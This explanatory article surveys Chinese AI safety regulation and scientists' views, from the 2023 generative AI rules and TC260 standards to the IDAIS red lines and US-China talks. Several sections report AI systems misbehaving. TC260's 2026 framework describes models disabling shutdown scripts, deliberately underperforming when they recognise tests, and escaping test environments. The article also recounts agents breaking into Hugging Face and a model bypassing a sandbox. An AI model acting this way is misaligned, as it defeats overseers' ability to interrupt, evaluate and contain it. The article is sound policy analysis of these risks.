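# Chinese government and Chinese scientists' positions on precautionary AI safety regulation

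## What precaution means, and what China's 2023 rules required

China was one of the first countries to write binding national rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2021 and 2023 its regulators issued rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and in late 2023 its leaders began asking other governments to keep AI under human control. Some of the country's best-known computer scientists have gone further. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, they have signed statements calling for limits on what AI systems may do. Analysts disagree about how far the government and the scientists each accept that AI should be restricted now because it might one day cause a catastrophe.

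### Four degrees of precaution

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has proved harm, because the possible harm is serious and uncertain. For example, an aviation regulator takes precautions when it keeps an aircraft type out of service until the maker has shown that it flies safely, rather than grounding it after a crash.

The concern here is catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI will cause or enable mass loss of life or a lasting loss of human control. For example, someone might use a model to build a biological weapon, or an AI system might act outside effective human direction and correction. Chinese texts call the second case loss of control (失控), a term they use loosely for anything from a misbehaving software agent to a threat to human survival.

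Governments can respond to such a risk more or less strongly, and four degrees are worth keeping apart:

1. **Naming the risk.** An official text acknowledges the danger.
2. **Monitoring it.** Someone has to look for warning signs, by testing models or collecting reports of incidents.
3. **Requiring evidence of safety before release.** The developer must show that a model is safe before the public can use it.
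4. **Halting or limiting development until safety is shown.** The developer may not build the model, or may not build it beyond some limit, without that evidence.

A developer loses nothing by naming a risk, but a halt could put it out of business. The same state may also demand evidence in advance about one harm and barely mention another.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase 发展和安全并重 in Article 3 of the 2023 rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) can be read in two ways. The usual official English translation is "equal emphasis on development and security", which means that officials should build up the AI industry while protecting the state's political stability, data and control over online content. A censor's keyword list would satisfy this reading. If *anquan* is translated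 as "safety", the phrase means that work on preventing accidents and loss of control should keep pace with work on capability, and a laboratory test for self-replication would satisfy it.

Translators have to choose between "security" and "safety". TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, used "security" in the English title of its 2024 standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, used "safety" in its 2024 translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, because it judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. That reading is generous, since the first risk the standard lists is incitement to subvert state power.

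### Who speaks, and with what force

The Communist Party's leadership sets the direction. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng ranked the documents of the Party's plenary meetings among the most authoritative signs of what leaders think. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety and governance. Ministries and regulators turn the leadership's direction into rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which specializes in controlling online content, leads on AI, and the ministries for science and for industry share the work. TC260 writes the technical standards under CAC guidance and involves companies in the drafting. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu helped draft the 2024 standard.

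State think tanks and professors supply many of the ideas for AI regulation. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan's 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment, highlights the China Academy for Information Communications Technology and a Tsinghua University institute on AI governance. In 2021, an expert committee with ties to the science ministry published ethical norms saying that humans should keep control of AI, and two groups of scholars have written their own draft AI laws. These texts are not binding until a ministry or the legislature adopts them.

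| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force for an AI developer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party resolution | Central Committee | None directly; ministries and regulators carry it out | Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, with penalties | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental regulation | CAC and ministries | Binding; most penalties come from existing laws | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
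| Technical standard | TC260 and the national standards authorities | Voluntary in form; weighty in practice, because companies use it for mandatory filings | TC260-003, 2024 |
| Framework or ethical norms | TC260, expert committees | Guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Diplomatic initiative | Top leader and Foreign Ministry | None; it addresses other governments | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 |

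### The Interim Measures of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the generative AI rules on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) classes them as a binding national regulation, a rank below law. The official text is the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), and AGORA has an English version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

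Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese law firm, told clients that this exemption "greatly reduces the compliance burden at the model development stage".

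Most of the duties concern content. Under Article 4, providers and users must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not generate material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads obscenity or harmful falsehoods. Providers must also work to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and get their training data from lawful sources. A provider who finds illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Inspectors may demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and regulators can suspend the service for serious violations.

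Article 17 places a heavier duty on providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", who must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The filing goes into the algorithm registry, a database that the CAC created in 2021 to learn how companies train and deploy algorithms that can sway the public. Article 17 does not state that the assessment must come before launch, but in practice the procedure has worked much like a licence. Sun and Zeng write in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to serve the public by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect.

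So China asks for evidence before release, but the evidence concerns familiar harms. None of the rules' 24 articles mentions loss of control, biological weapons or dangerous capabilities. An official question-and-answer text, the Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists the problems that prompted the rules: false information, violations of personal data rights, data security, and bias. It also quotes a Politburo instruction to value the development of general-purpose AI, foster innovation and take risk prevention seriously, without specifying which risks.

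The CAC's first version was stricter. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated the draft of 11 April 2023, and the marked-up comparison in Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) shows how much the agencies struck out in three months:

- The draft extended to research and development, and had no exemption for systems that stay in-house.
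- Every provider had to submit a security assessment before serving the public. The final text keeps this duty only for services that can influence opinion or mobilise people.
- Output had to be "true and accurate", and providers had to guarantee the quality of their training data. They now need only take "effective measures" to improve both.
- Providers had three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The retraining duty survives without the deadline.
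- The agencies dropped a real-name requirement for users and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. They also dropped a list of misuses that included writing malicious software, the draft's nearest approach to a dangerous capability.

Sheehan had called the truth requirement a "potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from the Berlin China studies institute MERICS, attributes the retreat to industry complaints and competition with the United States, whose export controls had already made it harder for Chinese firms to get advanced chips. Nobody on either side of that argument appears to have considered catastrophic risk.

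Article 3 of the final text promises "inclusive and prudent" supervision (包容审慎), along with regulation by category and grade. "Prudent" here refers at least partly to the regulator's caution about intervening too early, so the phrase can mislead readers looking for precaution about AI. The same sentence pledges to encourage innovation, and Han Kun Law Offices cite the phrase to explain why the final rules are lighter.

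### What the assessment tests

In February 2024, TC260 issued standard TC260-003, which gives details of the security assessment that the Measures leave out. One sentence of the standard covers risks well beyond content. In CSET's translation, providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks that generative AI may ...". They must be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and must focus on the danger that people will use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

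That wording is mandatory in form, because it uses the Chinese verb 应 ("shall") rather than 宜 ("should"), which the standard uses for recommendations. But the sentence is in Chapter 4, the general provisions, and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. Those chapters require a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and to test the model on at least 1,000 of them, with acceptable answers to 90 percent. The provider must also test the model on at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions it should refuse, with a refusal rate of 95 percent. On permissible questions, including ones about China's political system and history, the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

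The 31 risks are eight kinds of political or otherwise prohibited content, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial offences, seven violations of personal rights, and two kinds of unreliable answer in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not include self-replication or weapons design. A company can therefore file a report marked "conforms" on every line without checking whether its model can copy itself. Ng noticed the same gap in 2024. TC260 had named the risk and told companies to watch for it, but did not require them to test for it or report on it.

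In 2025 the authorities turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November of that year. The standard, translated in full by CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), no longer contains the sentence on long-term risks. It adds a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, but according to its introduction it mainly targets services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. TC260 addresses the more serious dangers in a separate guidance text, the AI Safety Governance Framework. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reported the release of its second version in September 2025.

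### One model in two places

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model that could talk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and releases it to the public as a chatbot. The Measures then apply in full, including the content rules, the training-data rules, and inspection. Because a popular chatbot can influence opinion, the company must also complete the security assessment and the algorithm filing. It must show that the model seldom produces subversive or discriminatory text, but it does not have to test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. If the company later catches a user seeking such help for an illegal purpose, it must act against that user and report the case, but this duty applies only once the misuse is under way.

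The company keeps an identical copy in its laboratory, where engineers use it to write code and run experiments. The Measures would apply to this copy only if the company offered it to the public. Until then, the company does not have to pass an assessment or make a filing for it, however capable the model becomes. China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply.

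The heavier duties, assessment and filing, depend on a service's influence over the public, regardless of whether its model has dangerous capabilities. The company would still have both duties if it replaced its public chatbot with a far weaker one for the same audience, but it would have neither if it kept the strong model and stopped offering it to the public.

Ng pointed out that if the CAC became concerned about biological weapons, it could ask developers to add tests for that risk to the self-assessments they already submit. That would bring evidence about catastrophic risk into the release procedure for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The procedure would still not cover models that remain in the laboratory.

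### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Three months after the Measures, on 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The initiative addressed the same technology in quite different language. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) presents it as a set of Chinese proposals for international discussion and rule-making.

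The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opens by acknowledging "unpredictable risks", the usual starting point for precautionary reasoning. Two of its proposals are partly precautionary. The first is that research and development bodies should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The second is that governments should promote testing and assessment according to levels of risk. Unlike the Measures, these clauses cover developers even if the public never uses their technology. The Initiative also calls for joint work against misuse by terrorists and for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

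Nothing in the Initiative binds developers. Its proposals are phrased as "we should" and "we call on", and it does not define risk levels, name a body to do the testing, set penalties or make release depend on test results. Its precaution consists of describing a danger in general terms and recommending monitoring, though a government could build on its testing clause to require evidence before release.

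Other clauses, by contrast, promote AI development. The Initiative asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security", so the ambiguity of *anquan* carries over into China's international proposals. It calls for all countries, whatever their size or social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and access to AI technologies on open-source terms. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and barriers that disrupt the global supply chain. This passage closely fits the American chip controls, but it could also apply to safety agreements. If a few leading states agreed to cap the most powerful models and then tried to hold everyone else to the cap, China could cite the Initiative against them.

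## The government's position: develop AI, keep it under human control, refuse a slowdown

In September 2026, the head of an American AI company made a similar proposal. He asked the whole industry to slow down, and in the same essay he asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. Two Chinese ministries rejected the idea within days. Yet over the previous two years, the Chinese government had warned about the danger of uncontrolled AI in its own documents, more plainly each time.

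### Why officials put development first

The official argument is that a country that stopped developing AI while its rivals continued would still face the risks, because others' models could attack its networks, and it would have weaker defences. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace.

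They had an example from July, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face analysed the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters. On this reasoning, failing to develop AI is itself the greatest insecurity. There are also economic reasons to develop AI. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article for the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu Xiaohui (2026) cites Xi Jinping's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank.

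Officials also want rules that change with the technology. The 2023 Measures dealt with chatbots, and three years later regulators worry more about agents. TC260 therefore recommends governance that "runs alongside" AI (随行伴跑), with sandboxes in which companies can test new products under supervision and correct their mistakes. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) published on *Qiushi*'s website, places China between the European Union and the United States. Zhong argues that the EU regulates so strictly that it hampers innovation, while the US trusts the market and neglects safety. Zhong accepts that loss of control is a real risk but insists that refusing to develop or use AI is never the answer, and wants governments to speed up their oversight while development continues.

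Chinese leaders also have a competitive reason to object to limits designed abroad. A cap on the most powerful models would preserve the ranking at the time it began, and American export controls already restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy. A Chinese leader who accepted both would be agreeing to stay behind. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) and its 2026 edition both list export restrictions by certain countries among the risks to AI, in the same chapter as poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, using *anquan* to mean security of supply.

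This is a good argument against slowing down alone, or on a rival's terms. It is weaker against a limit that inspectors could verify and that held American laboratories to the same standard, because China would lose no ground by complying. It also does not justify releasing models without testing them for dangerous capabilities. Rules that follow the technology work only if regulators notice harm in time to correct it. Regulators can make a company retrain a chatbot that spreads falsehoods, but they cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

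A later incident also weakened Zhong's contrast with the United States. The commentary cites the July break-in as proof that the American approach lets AI "derail", but in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### How catastrophic risk entered official texts

In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, joining the United States, Britain and others in acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

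The Party's leadership took up AI safety at home in July 2024, when the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of reform for years, adopted a resolution that calls for establishing a system of AI safety oversight (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause appears in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster relief, industrial accidents, food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity. These are hazards that can kill people, and the state has inspectors and emergency services to deal with them. The resolution covers generative AI separately, in a passage on governing the internet, so the oversight clause probably concerns more than online content. However, the clause is only a few words long and does not identify a danger, and *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

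Senior leaders also raised the theme with international audiences. In early 2025, one of China's seven highest officials warned in a Davos speech against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Later that year, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. He also called for balancing development and safety.

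### Three editions of the safety framework

The most detailed official writing on loss of control is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has published every September since 2024.

| Edition | Where loss of control appears | What the drafters describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Last item under "ethical risks" | A future AI gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans |
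| 2.0 (2025) | An expanded scenario, plus a new governing principle on "preventing loss of control" | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first; then the AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power |
| 3.0 (2026) | The preface, the governing principles and the risks of models and agents | Models have already resisted shutdown, hidden what they can do and broken out of tests |

The first edition named the risk, but its matching section on technical measures does not address it. That section covers discrimination and emergency controls for AI in sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the text, TC260 made a more promising proposal, which was for the state to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold and require them to have safety protections from the design stage onwards. This would cover powerful models that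 companies keep in their laboratories, which the 2023 Measures do not. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold.

Framework 2.0 was more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the framework's technical measures include kill switches, and that it has more than 30 safety guidelines for the different stages of a system's life, such as keeping a way to roll a model back to an earlier version. An expert interpretation on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against loss of control that threatens human survival and development. The drafters also acknowledged that people could misuse open-source models, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that their remedy was simply to assess more rigorously how flaws spread from such models.

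Not every official adviser considered loss of control urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank rated it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This is ordinary risk management, but a precautionary regulator would also consider how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

The third edition's stated aims make the innovative development of AI the "first priority" (第一要务) and commit the drafters to researching shared norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks. The first edition had the same priority but did not mention catastrophic risk. The list of risks that call for timely measures also changed. In 2024 it covered threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 list also includes threats to human survival and development.

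In the preface, TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of self-acceleration, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves in repeated cycles. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's pace and direction will outrun human foresight and control, but the preface does not propose limiting this self-improvement.

A box on unintended autonomous behaviour contains the strongest evidence in the document. Citing industry reports, the drafters describe three kinds of case:

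- Some models received an order to shut down and kept working, after altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems. This matches the Hugging Face incident.

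TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety evaluations work. The doubt about evaluations also applies to China's own release procedure, because a model that can recognise a test could answer the required question banks safely and then behave differently after release.

All three editions are guidance, so a developer would not break any rule merely by ignoring them. Geopolitechs describes the first as a "toolbox" rather than hard law, and the official announcement of the second calls it a technical document.

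### What carries more authority

In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which is binding. Article 20 directs the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article is in a chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers.

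A month earlier, TC260 had published practice guidelines on AI emergencies that describe what monitoring involves for a company. They sort incidents into four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should form response teams, hold drills, watch their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines cover illegal content, data breaches and cyberattacks but not loss of control, although a company could report that through the same channel.

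In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and under them, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Guidelines rank below a regulation such as the 2023 Measures, but these come from the regulator itself and apply human control to products already on sale. They mostly address everyday losses of control, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or spending money without permission.

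China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the country was accelerating research into one. Experts have continued to write drafts, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a new round in October. So far the state has preferred to add AI clauses to existing laws.

Xi Jinping gave concerns about loss of control of AI their highest-level endorsement in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says it contained his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. His January warning about loss of control, at a Politburo study session, concerned future technologies in general. In the July speech, he called for laws and regulations,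 technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and said that AI should always remain under human control. He also reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI, although models cannot be recalled once they are released this way.

Zhong's summary of the speech lists Xi's four proposals in order: openness and innovation first, then safety, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. The scope of "control" is uncertain. Wen Ping (2026), in *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"), had just taken up the theme in *Qiushi*, and Arcesati suggests that the Party is concerned with human judgment and human power in general, as well as with machines that disobey. Officials acted on the speech quickly. Framework 3.0 appeared two months later with the same list of laws, monitoring and emergency response, and TC260 presented it as a response to questions Xi had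 posed in Shanghai.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow development for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. The two requests are connected because American companies that slow down need some assurance that Chinese companies will not overtake them. Amodei told CBS that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. From Beijing's perspective, the proposal would slow AI development and also leave China with fewer chips.

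The replies came by Monday, 14 September. China's commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that the United States wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Qi (2026) argued in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that American calls for restraint serve to contain China.

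The commerce ministry rejected a businessman's proposal as if it came from the US government, which had made no such offer. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said on 15 September that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

Officials rejected the proposal in their replies but did not deny the risk. The closest they came to a denial was "fear-mongering," but in the same month the CAC drew attention to loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks, as Concordia AI reported, and TC260 published its box on models that resist shutdown. Officials can take these risks seriously and still refuse a plan that would widen the American lead. Neither ministry, in its reported remarks, set out terms on which China would slow down, so it is unclear whether they would accept a fairer plan. The complaint about export controls became harder to sustain in October,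 when China announced its own controls on AI technology.

On 16 November *Qiushi* went further than any of these texts, warning of an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The Chinese term is looser than the English one, and some readers take it to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The article did not call for a slowdown, but because *Qiushi* is the Party's theory journal, it shows that the editors consider human extinction a fit subject for cadres. It is weaker evidence of a decision by the leadership, since some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

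### Talks with the United States

By then the two governments were discussing AI directly. An earlier official dialogue had last met in May 2024. Donald Trump's state visit to China in May 2026 revived the subject and, according to Fudan University (2026), moved it into a more pragmatic framework. In late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Such a channel lets each side warn the other about an incident but does not restrict what either side builds.

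Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives AI one sentence. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua reports no agreement on this proposal. Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

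Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment appears in Xinhua's account. The disputes over AI chips and export controls, which had done much to discredit Amodei's proposal in Beijing, also remained unresolved, as Michelle Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

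## The scientists' position: red lines and proof of safety before release

Chinese officials warn that people could lose control of AI, but they have not told developers what they must prove before building a powerful model. Some of China's senior scientists have done so in joint statements with Western colleagues, signed since 2023, that put the burden of proof on the developer.

### The danger they describe

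The argument appeared in China by 2021, when Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and five colleagues published a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They reasoned that if a system can improve itself, each improvement may help it find the next one, so its abilities could quickly pass those of humans in an "intelligence explosion". Without sufficient countermeasures, they concluded, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that the reasoning was familiar abroad and that Gao's standing made it notable. Gao ran a major AI laboratory, sat on high-level advisory bodies and had lectured the Politburo on AI.

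Gao and Huang's paper, written well before ChatGPT, gives three reasons why such a system would be hard to control: nobody can interpret its workings, its algorithms and hardware can fail, and it may develop a "consciousness" that escapes human direction. The paper offers no workable plan for dealing with these risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving AGI human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only emulating a whole human brain would work.

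In October 2023 two other prominent Chinese scholars, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as co-authors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which the journal *Science* published the following May. They warned of large-scale misuse and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", and said that unchecked progress could lead to human extinction. They described the technical research needed for safety and called on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on it.

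### Why professors carry weight

Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He was born in China, spent thirty years at leading American universities and returned in 2004 to Tsinghua University in Beijing. There he created the Yao Class, a selective programme whose graduates have founded several of the country's leading AI start-ups. Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. In a 2024 speech in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

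Technology executives dominate the American debate on AI policy. Chinese executives are less eager and less able to dominate China's, according to Sheehan, and the government fills its advisory bodies largely with academics. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, chaired the science ministry committee behind the 2021 ethical norms for AI. The norms' principle of human control appeared two years later in President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, but neither document made anyone responsible for enforcing it.

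The same closeness limits what professors can say. University presidents are generally Party officials, and prominent academics seldom contradict settled policy in public, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not made up its mind. These scientists' public warnings are therefore reasonable evidence of what they think, and also suggest that the Party regards the subject as open.

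### The five red lines

The most detailed Chinese-backed demands came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with the warning that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", and recalls how scientists and governments worked together in the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. It then lists five red lines, things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

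- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the ability to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and help. A model would cross this line if it could install a working copy of itself on an outside server unaided, or build a new system as capable as itself.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly. An example would be an agent that, while doing an office task, gives itself administrator rights it does not need and blocks attempts to remove them.
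- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A chatbot would cross the line if novices got much further towards a usable pathogen with its help than with a search engine.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came close, and whether they crossed the line depends on how much damage counts as serious.
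- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines. A model that recognised tests for weapons knowledge and reliably failed them on purpose would qualify.

A model violates the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception if it has the ability, even if it never uses it, so a regulator could test for violations before release. The ban on power seeking covers only actions, so an inspector would have to observe the model seeking power, during a test or afterwards. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" also need numerical thresholds before anyone could enforce them, and the signatories left setting those for later.

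The red line on deception protects the other four, because a model that can fool its testers can pass any test. TC260 reported in 2026 that some models had deliberately underperformed in evaluations. The Beijing text forbids the ability to mislead "consistently", so regulators would have to decide how often a model must be able to mislead them before it crosses the line.

### What developers would have to prove

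The signatories wanted governments to "immediately" start registering AI models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. Registration was meant to let governments see the most advanced AI in their territory and stop dangerous models from being distributed or operated. Unlike the 2023 Measures, it would cover powerful models that stay in the laboratory. TC260 made its similar proposal six months later, but that does not prove the committee took the idea from the scientists.

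Regulators in each country would then adopt common requirements, and an international audit would check them. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. The signatories expected this to prevent companies from developing dangerous systems as well as deploying them. They also wanted measures against the spread of the most dangerous technologies, broad sharing of AI's benefits, and multilateral institutions with enforcement powers to govern AGI.

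IDAIS puts the "onus" on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, with evidence such as rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a regulator has to find a fault before it can act.

The standard also requires proof that developers may be unable to supply. Experiments lose much of their value if models can recognise them, and researchers are still far from being able to read a large model's reasoning from its internal workings. The signatories accepted that the methods were immature. They called for investment in automated testing and in red teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. But if a regulator applied the burden of proof strictly before those methods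 matured, it would have to halt every model near a red line. Supporters would say that precaution should work this way when the possible harm is human extinction. Opponents would say that nobody can prove a general-purpose technology will never cross a red line, so the standard would ban useful models along with dangerous ones.

### Who signed in Beijing

Of the 24 signatories, 13 worked in China, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They included:

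- Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, the last a former president of Baidu
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang and Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that hosted the meeting
- Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance

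Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* notes that neither Zhang Peng nor Li Hang had previously expressed major concern about risks from frontier AI. It adds that the statement contains no binding requirements, so their signatures committed neither company to anything.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It does not name the officials or mention any promise, and the organisers had reason to describe their guests as enthusiastic. But the meeting shows that serving officials were willing to hear a proposal to prohibit some kinds of AI.

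### How the demands changed from Oxford to London

The series had begun near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the signatories from Chinese institutions, joined a general appeal for coordinated research and governance to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from posing unacceptable risks. The Beijing meeting turned this appeal into a list of prohibitions, and participants at the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, considered how to enforce them.

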